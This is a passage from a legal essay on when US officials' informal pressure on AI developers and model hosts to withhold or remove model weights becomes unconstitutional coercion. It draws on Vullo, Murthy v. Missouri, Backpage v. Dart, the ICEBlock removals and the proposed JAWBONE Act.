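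Qualified immunity does not stop a court from ordering officials to end their threats, which is what the publishers in *Bantam Books* asked for. A developer with unpublished weights would probably prefer such an order to damages because it could then release them, but it would first have to prove that it had standing to seek the order.

### Four versions of a phone call

Suppose a developer plans to publish a model's weights next week, and a Commerce Department official phones to ask it not to. The department issues export licenses for advanced chips, so the official has power over the company however she phrases the request. Suppose also that a court would treat the weights as speech.

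Suppose first that she says only that the government would prefer the company not to publish, and then ends the call. This is lawful because she has been polite and has mentioned no consequences, even though her authority over the company counts against her and the company may well feel nervous. The letter a New York official wrote to department stores about a board game was easier to defend because he had no power over them. But if authority alone made a request coercive, no regulator could ask a regulated company for anything. Repeated calls and a visit from federal agents would make the request look much more like the one in *Zieper*.

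Now suppose she invites the company to a classified briefing, where government testers show that the model could help a novice produce a dangerous virus once its refusals are trained away. She then asks the company to keep the weights private. This is lawful too, and easier to defend than the bare request, because she is warning about what criminals might do with the model. The fourth factor concerns what the government might do to the company. The evidence isn't a threat just because it is classified, although the executives will find it harder to judge because they can't show it to outside experts.

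A government official should be careful about telling a company that it might be legally responsible for an attack. In 2015 an appeals court considered letters from an Illinois sheriff, Thomas Dart, asking Visa and Mastercard to stop processing payments for Backpage, a website that carried sex ads. A member of his staff had suggested in a memo giving the card companies "reminders" of their potential liability. As Volokh recounts, the judges treated the memo as evidence of the letters' purpose and held that Backpage had a good First Amendment claim.

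In a third version of the call, the official gives no evidence. She asks the company not to publish and then mentions that its application for a license to ship chips to an overseas data centre is still under review. This is unlawful for much the same reason as Vullo's alleged offer to Lloyd's. The license has nothing to do with the weights, and the only obvious reason to mention it is to show the company what it could lose. The call would still be unlawful if she said that approval might come sooner if the company cooperated. Judges ask how a reasonable listener would have understood her, and a reasonable executive would hear a threat, even if she later insisted that she was just passing on news.

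In 2025, Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), did something similar in public. He reminded broadcasters that they hold licenses from his agency and said that they could take action over the comedian Jimmy Kimmel or there would be "additional work for the FCC ahead". Volokh thinks these remarks may have been an unconstitutional threat.

The hardest case to judge is a polite request from a department that has just penalised one of the developer's rivals, because its legality depends heavily on why the rival was penalised. If the department fined the rival for smuggling chips, and the rival had no plans to publish a model, the developer can infer little from the fine about how it will be treated. If the rival had refused the same request, published its weights and then been fined for a minor old violation, the developer would have good reason to expect the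 same treatment. A court can find a threat even if the official never stated one, and Vullo's courteous letters looked worse because of what she had allegedly said two months earlier.

Most real disputes would fall between those extremes, and *Vullo* gives little guidance on them. Brian Knight of the Mercatus Center told Bloomberg Government (*Financial Regulators See Win in High Court's Narrow NRA Ruling*) that the justices all thought Vullo had gone far over the line, wherever it might be. Bloomberg Law headlined its article *NRA Ruling Doesn't Clarify Boundaries of Official Censorship*. A developer in such a dispute would want the department's internal emails, as the Backpage memo suggests, but would normally have to survive a motion to dismiss before it could demand them.

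The official could try to remove the doubt by promising that nothing depends on the company's answer. Volokh is sceptical of such promises when they come from one agency. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA used to tell social media companies that it would not act against them if they ignored the information it sent. Volokh points out that the companies had little reason to fear CISA, which did not regulate them, and more reason to fear other parts of the government. A promise from the Commerce Department would likewise do little to reassure a developer that also depends on Pentagon contracts, because few officials can make a promise that covers the whole administration.

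### Missouri's letters about chatbots

In 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. According to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, he complained that their chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last when asked to compare the past five presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that the companies had deceived consumers by presenting such answers as unbiased fact, and said the answers might violate Missouri law. He demanded many internal documents, including any about suppressing information to produce a "deliberately curated response".

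Bailey's letters look coercive on nearly every factor. He accused the companies of misconduct and suggested that they might have broken the consumer protection law, which he enforces. There is less evidence of how the companies took the letters, because OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft either declined to comment or did not reply to Platformer.

Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, applied *Vullo* to the letters. She said Bailey's power to enforce consumer protection law does not let him threaten an investigation to change how companies' products discuss Trump. Evelyn Douek of Stanford thought it was ridiculous to call the rankings fraud. If a chatbot's answers are speech, the companies would have a strong case.

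They showed little interest in bringing one. Douek said that the formal rule doesn't matter if companies have political reasons to appease officials. She also noted that officials who send such letters often aren't trying to win in court. An official who obtains a company's internal emails can use the potential embarrassment to demand changes. Bailey knew the arguments against this kind of pressure well, since he had helped lead the *Murthy* lawsuit over federal officials' dealings with social media companies.

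The Missouri letters concerned chatbots that companies run themselves. Meta had also published the weights of the Llama models behind its chatbot. For those models, pressure like Bailey's could affect only the next release, perhaps by persuading Meta to train it to describe the President more favorably.

Bailey was also objecting to a political opinion, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than almost anything else. An official worried about the information a model can provide about pathogens has a much better reason to intervene. That concern might help the government defend a law restricting such models, but it would not entitle the official to make threats. In *Zieper*, the court thought a jury could find coercion even though the officials were worried about public safety.

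### Room to warn about danger

Officials will sometimes know about a danger before the developer does, and if they are afraid to contact the developer, people could die. Vullo made a milder version of this argument to the Supreme Court, saying that a ruling for the NRA would stifle government speech and hamper law enforcement.

Justice John Marshall Harlan raised similar concerns in his 1963 dissent in *Bantam Books*. He thought Rhode Island was making a reasonable attempt to deal with juvenile delinquency. He found the commission's letters overbearing but thought "a word to the wise" could fix that. He also argued that publishers and distributors with good lawyers could refuse to cooperate and let a court decide whether a book was obscene.

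Harlan's last point applies more strongly to an AI developer than to Silverstein. A wholesaler loses little by dropping one paperback, while a developer may have spent millions of dollars on its model and has more reason to fight for it. But a developer may also need chip licenses or federal contracts, which Silverstein did not need.

*Bantam Books* had already allowed law enforcement officers to talk privately with a distributor before going to court, if they were genuinely trying to help him obey a valid law. In *Vullo*, the Court added that officials remain free to condemn views they disagree with and to prosecute actual violations. An official can therefore tell a developer everything she knows about the risk and ask it to wait. The phone-call example shows how little the law limits her, because mentioning the chip license would have added nothing to the warning in the classified briefing.

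Some officials may still say less than they are allowed to. After the ruling, a former insurance commissioner told Bloomberg Government that regulators could keep issuing guidance on reputational risk, but might be more careful to discuss an industry's conduct in general rather than single out companies or advocacy groups. That approach suits insurance better than AI, because a useful warning about a dangerous model has to name the model, and usually only one company can decide whether to publish its weights.

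Secrecy is a more serious problem. Sotomayor wrote that voters can hold officials responsible for their public statements, but that elections are a poor check on threats made in private. Evidence about a dangerous model often has to stay private because the details could help an attacker, so the warnings that officials have the best reasons to give are also hard for anyone else to examine.

Better records would help judges tell persuasion from coercion. In his Senate testimony, Volokh called several of the committee's proposals promising, including more transparency about agencies' contacts with private companies and a way for platforms to report pressure. The committee also wanted safeguards to keep the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, from restricting speech in the name of preventing harm. If officials had to keep a confidential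 record of each request to withhold weights, a judge could check whether they had talked about viruses or about chip licenses.

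## Murthy v. Missouri: who can sue over informal pressure

A court can rule on a government threat, however blatant, only if someone with standing sues. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), decided less than a month after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court overturned an order against federal officials who had pressed social media companies to remove posts. The Court did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone, because it found that none of the plaintiffs had standing.

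### What officials asked of the platforms

The platforms were removing falsehoods before federal officials took much interest. Facebook began taking down health misinformation in 2018, and by January 2020 it was deleting posts about Covid cures that it considered false. That year it asked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for reliable information to show its users. The CDC later alerted platforms to false claims that were spreading and sent example posts. The FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA concentrated on elections. Shortly before the 2020 election, the FBI warned of a possible Russian leak of hacked material, and some platforms then banned posts containing hacked material.

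White House staff were much blunter. In 2021 Rob Flaherty, the director of digital strategy, repeatedly questioned Facebook about vaccine posts. When the company declined to remove a Tucker Carlson video about the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, he wrote that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection". Andy Slavitt, a Covid adviser, told Facebook that the White House was considering its options. White House spokespeople publicly raised the possibility of changing antitrust law and Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post.

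Missouri and Louisiana sued in May 2022, and five individuals joined them that August. Three were doctors who had criticised policies such as lockdowns and vaccine mandates. The others were Jim Hoft, who runs a conservative news site, and Jill Hines, a Louisiana campaigner against mask and vaccine mandates. All seven plaintiffs wanted a court to stop officials from pressing platforms to suppress speech, but they did not sue the platforms.

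### The injunction and the Fifth Circuit's two tests

On July 4, 2023, Terry Doughty, a federal district judge in Louisiana, barred several agencies from even urging or encouraging platforms to remove protected speech. His order would have outlawed much ordinary persuasion. That autumn, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, narrowed the order to prohibit only coercion and significant encouragement.

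The judges tested for coercion by asking whether officials had compelled a company's decision by hinting at punishment. They defined significant encouragement as active, meaningful control over a private decision, which officials could exercise by entangling themselves in the company's decision-making or by helping to carry out the decision. The judges concluded that the White House, the Surgeon General's office and the FBI had probably both coerced and significantly encouraged the platforms. They thought the CDC and CISA had probably violated the First Amendment through significant encouragement alone.

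The finding about the CDC is the most relevant to AI, because an agency that tests models also supplies expertise and may threaten nobody. If government testers send a developer their results and leave the decision to the company, they do not control it. If the company promises to keep its weights private until the testers approve, the testers arguably control it, even if the company asked for their help. Under the Fifth Circuit's test, such complete deference could make the company's decision count as the government's.

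Courts may well not adopt that test. The Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit's judgment and expressed no view on whether the lower court had stated the standard correctly. The result in *Blum v. Yaretsky*, where the phrase "significant encouragement" appears, is also unfavorable to plaintiffs. Medicaid patients had sued over nursing homes' decisions to transfer them to cheaper care. The state paid for the care and regulated the homes, but the Court held that the transfers were private decisions because they rested on medical judgments. A developer that reads a government test report and makes its own decision is in much the same position as the nursing homes.

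### Why no plaintiff had standing

Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote the opinion for six justices. Officials had sent the messages, but platforms had restricted the posts, so the plaintiffs had to show that the messages caused the restrictions. Because they also sought an injunction against future conduct, they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict at least one plaintiff's speech in response to something at least one of the officials did.

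The platforms' own motives made this difficult. Facebook had expanded its rules on Covid misinformation in early February 2021, before White House officials began contacting it. Platforms sometimes told officials that a flagged post broke no rule, and they also consulted outside experts. Barrett accepted that officials had influenced some decisions. But the Fifth Circuit had attributed every decision at least partly to them, relying on findings by Doughty that she thought were often wrong. For example, when an official asked Twitter to remove an account impersonating President Biden's granddaughter, Twitter told him about a portal for reporting similar problems. Doughty described this as Twitter setting up a streamlined process for censorship requests from the White House.

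Barrett also required each plaintiff to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform restricted the plaintiff's posts on that topic. Most couldn't. The doctors complained about restrictions by Twitter and LinkedIn but relied on messages between the White House and Facebook, and there was no evidence that White House officials had ever contacted LinkedIn. Hoft blamed the FBI's warnings about hacked material for Twitter's action against a post with photos of Hunter Biden, but Twitter had applied its rule against sharing intimate images without consent, and Hoft's brother had written the post.

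Hines came closest to showing standing. Facebook deleted one of her organisation's groups in July 2021, three months after a White House official suggested that it stop recommending groups with a history of vaccine misinformation. But Facebook had replied that it no longer recommended any health groups, and deleting a group is different from not recommending it. Facebook had also started limiting the reach of her pages in October 2020, before Biden took office.

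Even if the plaintiffs had proven a link to past pressure, they would still have had to show that the pressure was likely to happen again. By the time Hines joined the lawsuit in August 2022, the White House had largely stopped pressing platforms about Covid, and CISA had stopped forwarding reports about election posts. An order against the officials would also have left Facebook free to keep its rules, including any adopted under pressure. Facebook was still restricting her vaccine posts in the spring of 2023, while the government was winding down its pandemic response.

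Finally, the plaintiffs argued that they had a right to hear what other users would have said. Barrett replied that this would let any user sue over anyone else's censorship, and that a listener needs a concrete connection to the speaker to sue. She gave the example of professors who challenged the government's refusal of a visa to someone they had invited to speak at a conference.

Barrett added that if the plaintiffs had been seeking damages, tracing their past injuries would have been "the whole ball game". They would not have had to predict what officials would do next. But a damages suit was of little use to them because of the limits on claiming damages from federal officials.

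### Alito's dissent

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, thought Hines had standing and the White House had coerced Facebook. He stressed that the company had much to fear because it depended on Section 230, its chief executive had called a possible antitrust suit an "existential" threat, and it needed American diplomats to defend its interests in Europe. When the White House complained, Facebook apologised and promised to limit the spread of posts that discouraged vaccination, although it conceded that users' stories of their own experiences were often true.

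Alito also quoted a Facebook executive, who wrote that the company had removed posts suggesting that Covid leaked from a laboratory because "we were under pressure from the administration and others to do more". A company can have its own reasons for a policy and still apply it more harshly because officials are angry, so Alito had a good point about causation. Barrett's best reply was that Alito had drawn links to Hines's posts that Hines herself had never claimed.

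Alito thought the majority was demanding more proof than the Court had required in 2019, when states challenged a plan to ask about citizenship on the census. The states did not have to identify which households would fail to respond because of the question. Barrett answered that the evidence of the question's effect had been clear, while Facebook had been restricting posts like Hines's before the White House got involved. Genevieve Lakier, speaking on Stanford Law School's *The Supreme Court’s Jawboning Decision*, found Alito inconsistent because the majority was following *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), in which he had written that plaintiffs can't rely on speculation about future harm.

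Barrett seems right that the White House campaign had mostly ended by the time Hines sued. But under her reasoning, officials can press a company hard for a year, get what they want, and stop before anyone has the evidence to sue. To stop a release of model weights, they might need only one successful phone call. Alito warned that officials would conclude from the decision that a sophisticated enough campaign of coercion "may get by".

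### How the case ended

The ruling did not end the lawsuit. Doughty decided that the plaintiffs could still try to prove standing, and in November 2024 he let them request more documents from the government. Under Donald Trump, the government then took the plaintiffs' side. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump signed Executive Order 14149, *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship*. In it, he wrote that the previous administration had "trampled free speech rights", often by putting coercive pressure on social media companies. He told the attorney general to investigate the government's conduct over the previous four years and recommend remedies.

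The order also forbids officials to spend federal resources on conduct that would unconstitutionally abridge a citizen's speech. This adds little to what the Constitution already forbids, and people cannot sue to enforce the order. The order hasn't stopped Trump from applying pressure himself. Reason's *Two Senators Offer a Bipartisan Solution to Censorship by Proxy* (2026) contrasts it with his demands that ABC punish Jimmy Kimmel.

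By 2026, two of the doctors who had sued the government were working for it, including Jay Bhattacharya, who ran the National Institutes of Health. The remaining plaintiffs and the administration signed a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, on March 23, 2026. Judge Doughty approved it, according to Particle News.

An agreement with the plaintiffs bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA for ten years from threatening to punish social media companies unless they suppress protected speech, and from directing or vetoing the companies' moderation decisions. The agencies may still give companies information and say that posts are wrong. The agreement applies to five platforms and covers only posts by the plaintiffs, including Missouri and Louisiana officials acting in their official roles. *Missouri Leads In First Amendment Victory*, from the Missouri attorney general, describes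 it much more broadly, as protecting the speech of the American people. If an agency breaks the agreement, the plaintiffs must give it 15 business days to fix the breach, and after that the court can do little more than order it to retract what it said.

The agreement does not bind the White House, whose staff sent the harshest messages, or the FBI. The government admitted nothing and kept its authority to investigate threats to national security. The agreement does not protect AI developers. Because the parties settled, no court will use the case to decide how much government encouragement violates the First Amendment.

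### Suing over weights that nobody published

Suppose a developer announces that it will publish a model's weights on Monday. On Friday, a Commerce Department official mentions the company's pending chip license and asks it to keep the weights private, and the company agrees. If the company sued, it could establish standing fairly easily. The official pressured the company directly, so the court would not have to guess how a third party had reacted. The harm would also continue as long as the threat did, whereas Hines had to predict further pressure. A court could order the official to withdraw the threat, and the company could then publish.

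A researcher who had planned to study the model would find it much harder to sue, because she would have to show that the call caused the company's decision. The company could say that it feared losing paying customers who could run the model themselves, that it didn't want competitors to build on the model, or that it had lost confidence in its own safety tests. If it had begun to reconsider the release before Friday, a court would probably view it as acting for its own reasons, as the Supreme Court viewed Facebook in *Murthy*.

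She would be better placed than Hines to show causation. The *Murthy* record ran to more than 26,000 pages because dozens of officials had discussed different topics with several platforms over several years. Here one official called one company about one model, and the company reversed itself within days. That timing would be strong evidence that the call caused the reversal, but she would first have to find out about the call. The *Murthy* plaintiffs used officials' public boasts about working with platforms to obtain internal emails, whereas a private phone call to a developer leaves outsiders with nothing comparable.

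Even with a recording of the call, she would face two more obstacles. Because she is trying to receive the company's speech rather than publish her own, she needs a concrete connection to the company. A written promise of the weights for a particular project might be enough, since it resembles the professors' invitation to their speaker. A startup that had built a product around the promised model might also qualify, but someone who only hoped to download it would not.

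The other obstacle is that a court order against the official would not require the company to release the weights, so the researcher would need evidence that the company would release them once the threat was gone. The best evidence would be a statement from the company, but a company willing to say this in court could have brought the case itself.

### When the developer goes along with it

Many developers would rather comply than sue. OpenAI complied when the administration asked it in June 2026 to restrict GPT-5.6. A company that complies may agree with the officials, in which case the officials have violated nobody's rights, or it may resent the request but value its contracts and licenses more than one release. Outsiders see the same announcement either way. Some companies may welcome the request because it gives them a respectable reason to keep a valuable model to themselves.

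The wholesaler in *Bantam Books* gave in, but the publishers had lost sales and sued. An AI developer publishes its own weights, so if it gives in to direct pressure from officials, nobody else has such an obvious injury. Clay Calvert notes in *The JAWBONE Act* (2026) that a law restricting speech is public and people can challenge it promptly in court, but informal pressure may never come to light.

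This would make voluntary restraint legally quite safe for the government. If a president promised Beijing that American companies would hold back their most dangerous weights, and persuaded the companies to agree, probably no court would review the arrangement. The lack of review would help officials who were honest about a real danger, but it would equally help officials who exaggerated the danger or threatened the companies. The president's promise would last only as long as every important developer cooperated, because one that refused could publish its weights and would have standing to sue if officials threatened it.

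### Studying, disclosing and suing over jawboning

The mildest proposal, Section 141 of the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (GAAIA), would have the Secretary of Commerce study how officials' dealings with AI platforms affect protected speech and what policies could curb jawboning. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the 269-page draft in early June 2026, and it was still out for discussion when the Cato Institute reviewed it later that month. Cato objected that researchers and Congress have already studied jawboning extensively, and proposed making officials disclose their contacts instead. It also noted that the export controls on Anthropic had limited access to AI more than informal pressure had. Because the Commerce Department imposed those controls, it is an odd choice to conduct the study.

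FIRE drafted the Social Media Administrative Reporting Transparency (SMART) Act, which Congress has not passed. According to FIRE's *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech*, the bill would require federal officials to disclose their communications with online services, including chatbots, about moderating content. Such a record could have helped Hines match a government message to a restriction. It would help less with model weights unless the law clearly covered them, because a request not to publish a model may not count as a communication about content moderation.

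The *JAWBONE Act* (2026), which Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced on June 11, would go further and let people sue. It would bar federal officials from coercing, or trying to coerce, a broadcaster, online service or AI provider into changing what it carries or generates. People harmed by a violation could claim damages and legal fees, and state attorneys general could sue on behalf of residents.

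Several provisions of the Cruz-Wyden bill respond to the problems in *Murthy*. Its sponsors complain in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights* that courts dismiss cases when officials leave office or administrations change. A claim for damages survives those changes because the plaintiff only has to prove what happened in the past. If the government challenged a plaintiff's standing, a judge could also allow up to 30 days of limited discovery, extendable once, to look for evidence.

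Congress can create a right to sue, but the Constitution still requires a plaintiff to show a real injury that the official caused. Cruz was therefore too optimistic when he told the Senate Commerce Committee that the bill would give standing to people who believe officials harmed their speech (Roll Call, *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel*, 2026). The researcher would still have to prove that the phone call caused her to lose access to the weights.

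At least every 120 days, agencies would also have to report their contacts with companies about what the companies publish, and a public website would summarise those contacts. Classified information is exempt, so agencies could leave out briefings in which officials warn a developer about a dangerous model. A company that did not want to sue could file a complaint through the website, and the agency's inspector general and congressional committees would receive it. The bill forbids retaliation for complaining, but a developer waiting for a chip license might still be reluctant to complain.

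The committee approved the bill 18 to 10 on September 16, 2026, and sent it to the full Senate. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027. Three Democrats voted for it, but Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted to remove the references to AI providers. She gave the example of an Energy Department employee asking a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium. The bill exempts lawful enforcement of federal law, but no federal law sets standards for AI, so she feared the employee could be sued. Her amendment failed 15 to 13, although Cruz promised to keep working with her on how the bill treats AI.

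Cantwell's example is less worrying than it sounds, because the bill prohibits coercion, not requests. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning* (2026) says officials could still share information and respond to emergencies. Judges would also consider whether the official had offered useful facts or made clear that the request had no legal force. But the bill's definition of coercion includes implying the possibility of any "unfavorable action", and a nervous employee might decide it was safer not to call. Congress could reduce that risk by protecting good-faith warnings about weapons and cyberattacks, without excluding AI companies from the bill.

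The bill as introduced fits open weights badly. It covers pressure on an AI provider to change the information a system produces, or to limit how people who create content interact with the system. A demand to keep weights private might count as limiting interaction, but that reading is strained. The bill also covers pressure on an online service to remove information, which would more naturally include a threat that made Hugging Face delete a model. In either case, the bill protects only expression that the First Amendment already covers, so a court would still have to decide whether weights are speech. An official could not escape liability simply by saying she had believed they weren't.

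## App removals and pressure on those who host software

Officials who want an open-weight model taken down could pressure the host that distributes it, such as Hugging Face. No court appears to have ruled on such pressure over model weights. The closest recent case about software began in October 2025, when Apple removed ICEBlock, an iPhone app for reporting sightings of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers, after the Justice Department demanded its removal.

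### What officials demanded

Officials had been threatening people connected with ICEBlock for months. Attorney General Pam Bondi said on Fox News that its developer, Joshua Aaron, had "better watch out". According to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Trump Admin In Battle Over ICE Monitoring Tools*, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem said her department and Bondi's were looking into whether they could prosecute CNN for reporting on the app.

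On September 24, 2025, a gunman fired at an ICE building in Dallas, killing two detainees and wounding a third, DW reported. He had reportedly looked up tracking apps beforehand, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *ICE tracking app removed from Apple App Store*. On October 2, Bondi said that her department had contacted Apple that day "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app" and that Apple had removed it.

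Apple gave a different reason for the removal. In an email to Aaron, which Police1 quoted, it cited information from law enforcement and said people could use the app's location information to harm officers. Apple also removed a similar app called Red Dot. The next day it removed Eyes Up, a different kind of app that Mark Hodges built to preserve videos of ICE operations. He and his moderators review each video before it appears on a map. FIRE, which represents Hodges, says in *Rosado et al. v. Bondi et al* that Apple had closely examined and approved Eyes Up a month earlier. Apple now told Hodges that the app broke a rule against "mean-spirited" content.

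Less than two weeks later, Facebook disabled "ICE Sightings – Chicagoland", a group with at least 70,000 members. Kassandra Rosado, a jewelry seller, had started it for friends and other small business owners. Bondi posted the same day that Facebook had acted after "outreach" from her department. She added that the department would "continue engaging tech companies", the Miami Herald reported.

That December, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Press Apple, Google Over Apps Used to Track Law Enforcement* (2025) announced that the committee had written to both companies about its investigation of such apps. It stated as fact that the Dallas gunman had used ICEBlock to track agents, whereas FBI Director Kash Patel had said that the gunman had researched apps of this kind.

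### Two lawsuits

Rosado and Hodges's company sued Bondi and Noem in Chicago in February 2026. On April 17, Judge Jorge Alonso granted them a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. He found that officials had probably violated the First Amendment by demanding the removals and hinting that Apple and Facebook might be prosecuted if they refused, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi*. Engadget's *Judge sides with creators of banned ICE trackers* reports that he called the officials' public posts "thinly veiled threats".

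Alonso's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2026) forbids any action, "formal or informal", to pressure Facebook over Rosado's group or Apple over Eyes Up. It requires the government's lawyers to send a copy to both companies and to everyone there whom officials contacted about the removals. It does not require either company to restore anything, since neither is a defendant.

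Alonso refused to dismiss the case in August. In November the government settled and agreed to make the injunction permanent, according to Focal News' *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026). In May, Calvert had written in *Online Speech and Jawboning Hypocrisy* (2026) that a permanent injunction would mean Bondi and Noem had embraced the kind of jawboning that Trump condemned on his first day back in office. Because of the settlement, no appeals court will review Alonso's reasoning, and other judges are free to ignore it.

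Aaron's own lawsuit, filed in Washington, D.C., in December 2025, has moved more slowly. By mid-November 2026, Judge Dabney Friedrich had not ruled on the government's motion to dismiss, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*. The government argues that officials criticised the app but made no threats, and that Apple had its own reasons to remove it. Aaron replies that Bondi publicly said the government had demanded the removal and Apple had complied. He also says that after four officials warned him he was under investigation, he dropped plans for an Android version, changed his travel and switched to encrypted messages.

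Bondi's boast gives Aaron much better evidence of causation than the *Murthy* plaintiffs had. He may find coercion harder to prove, because what Apple heard about the shooting could have persuaded it to remove the app. Apple's position, as reported in September 2026, was that concerns about agents' safety, including the administration's, had prompted the decision (Sellers, 2026, *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents’ safety*). Apple had given its reasons in a July letter to Representative Jamie Raskin, who disputed them and asked for an independent review (Alvarado, 2026, *Apple Faces Scrutiny for Removing Apps Alerting Users to ICE Operations*).

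Apple's explanation that it removed ICEBlock for safety reasons also makes it less likely that a court order would bring the app back, since Apple may keep it out even after the government's threat is gone. But Apple would have reason to give that explanation even if it had given in to government pressure, because it still has to deal with the same administration.

### Why Backpage could prove causation

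Alonso took the wording of his order largely from *Backpage.com v. Dart* (2015), which raised the same problem. In that case, a website that carried sex ads sued Thomas Dart, an Illinois sheriff. The Seventh Circuit decided the case, and that court's rulings bind federal judges in Chicago but not in Washington.

Dart had already sued Craigslist over similar ads and lost. In June 2015 he wrote to Visa and Mastercard as sheriff, asking them to "cease and desist" from letting people use their cards to buy ads on Backpage. He cited the federal money-laundering law and asked each company to name a contact for his office. Within two days, both companies had barred the use of their cards on Backpage.

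Visa later said it had not felt threatened. Judge Richard Posner, who wrote the opinion, found this unpersuasive because an executive was unlikely to admit to being afraid of a sheriff. An internal email was better evidence, since in it a Visa employee had described the approach from Dart's office as blackmail. Posner thought a threat from a law enforcement officer could be coercive even though Dart had no power to regulate or prosecute the card companies over these payments.

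Backpage could link its loss to government pressure more easily than the *Murthy* plaintiffs, who had to untangle messages from many officials to several platforms with motives of their own. Visa and Mastercard stopped processing Backpage's payments within two days of receiving a letter from one official, Sheriff Dart. That timing made it very unlikely that each company had acted independently out of dislike for sex ads. Dart was also still pursuing his campaign when Backpage sued, so the judges did not have to guess whether the pressure would resume.

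Eyes Up looks a lot like Backpage. Apple reviewed and approved the app, then removed it a month later, a day after the Justice Department's demand about ICEBlock. ICEBlock is a harder case because Apple had a history of rejecting comparable apps. Tsai (2025), in *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store*, was surprised it had lasted so long, because Apple doesn't allow apps that crowdsource the locations of drunk-driving checkpoints. He compared it to HKmap Live, a Hong Kong app that Apple removed in 2019.

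### When a host applies its own rules

A company that hosts model weights may remove a model for almost any reason of its own. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber had trained on posts from an abusive message board. The company made that decision itself, so it raised no First Amendment issue. The same would be true if a government tester sent Hugging Face evidence that a model could write dangerous malware, and the company checked the evidence and removed the model under an existing rule.

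A useful test is whether the host would have done the same if an academic had sent it the same evidence. Its past removals help to answer that. If Hugging Face had already removed similar models that no official had mentioned, a court would probably accept that it was applying its own rule. If it left equally capable models online and removed only the one an official named, the rule would look like an excuse, as a rule against "mean-spirited" content does when applied to an archive of reviewed videos.

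Officials might achieve more by asking a host to change its rules than by asking it to remove a model. Suppose Hugging Face banned models above some level of cyber capability after officials pressured it in a few phone calls. Every later removal would follow from a published policy, and a developer whose model was removed two years later would struggle to trace the removal to the calls. As in *Murthy*, a court order against the officials would leave the policy in place.

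### What a lawful takedown request would contain

Suppose an agency learns that a model on Hugging Face can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. The agency could lawfully write to Hugging Face, name the model and version, describe the tests and results, and ask the company to consider whether the model breaks the site's rules. The letter should say that no law requires removal and that the company may refuse. It should preferably come from the people who ran the tests, not from a prosecutor. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a plausible sender, although its parent, the Commerce Department, also controls export licenses.

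The letter should not hint at an investigation or mention the company's contracts. An official may explain a law that applies to the host, and a court order or a notice about stolen files would raise different issues. But no federal statute prohibits an American host from distributing an American developer's weights, so a vague reference to "potential liability" would serve mainly to frighten the host, as Dart's reference to money laundering did. Prosecutors eventually shut Backpage down by seizing it in 2018 as part of a criminal case, but they have no comparable law to use against weights merely because a model is dangerous.

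Officials' other public statements matter too. A courteous letter to Hugging Face would look much more coercive if the attorney general had gone on television that week to warn the model's developer to watch out, or had announced afterwards that she had demanded the removal.

Alonso's order forbids officials to "demand or pressure" as well as to threaten, which goes further than the order in *Backpage*. That does not make every demand illegal. Judges can impose stricter limits on officials who have probably broken the law than the First Amendment imposes on other officials, and a firm request that carries no threat is still persuasion under *Vullo*.

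### Who could sue

Hugging Face could sue most easily, because officials would have threatened it directly, but it probably wouldn't. Neither Apple nor Facebook sued over the ICE removals, and both have far more money for lawyers. A host with an enormous number of models loses little by dropping one, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has large federal contracts to protect.

The developer has more reason to sue than the host does, and could challenge pressure on an intermediary as Backpage and Rosado did. It would want evidence that the host had accepted the model, heard from an official and removed it soon afterwards. This is much easier to get when officials boast in public about the pressure. If they keep quiet and the host cites only its own rules, the developer may never learn that an official contacted the host.

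A developer would also first have to persuade a court that the First Amendment covers weights, because weights don't carry messages between users the way Eyes Up does. Rosado and Hodges did not face this obstacle. Posts and videos about law enforcement are plainly speech, so Alonso could protect Eyes Up without deciding whether an app's code is itself speech.

Many of the models that worry officials most come from China, and their developers would struggle to bring a First Amendment claim. The Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020) that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. An American who fine-tuned a Chinese model and uploaded the result would have a better claim, at least over that version. American users could cite *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Court protected people's right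 to receive foreign political mail. But the people who sued in that case were the mail's addressees, and after *Murthy* a person who merely wanted to download a model would probably lack standing.

### What copies and mirrors leave

ICEBlock was unusually easy to suppress because it had no website or Android version, so Apple controlled the only way to get it. Tsai expected the removal to end the service eventually, since people who already had the app could keep using it but would get no updates and could not move it to a new phone. An app for sharing sightings also becomes less useful as fewer people report them.

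A downloaded model has none of those weaknesses, because the weights keep working without updates or a connection to the developer or other users, and anyone who has them can upload them elsewhere. American officials have little influence over Chinese hosts such as Alibaba's ModelScope, and file-sharing networks have no company in charge for them to pressure. Even Rosado's group, which depended entirely on Facebook, came back as a second group with about 50,000 members.

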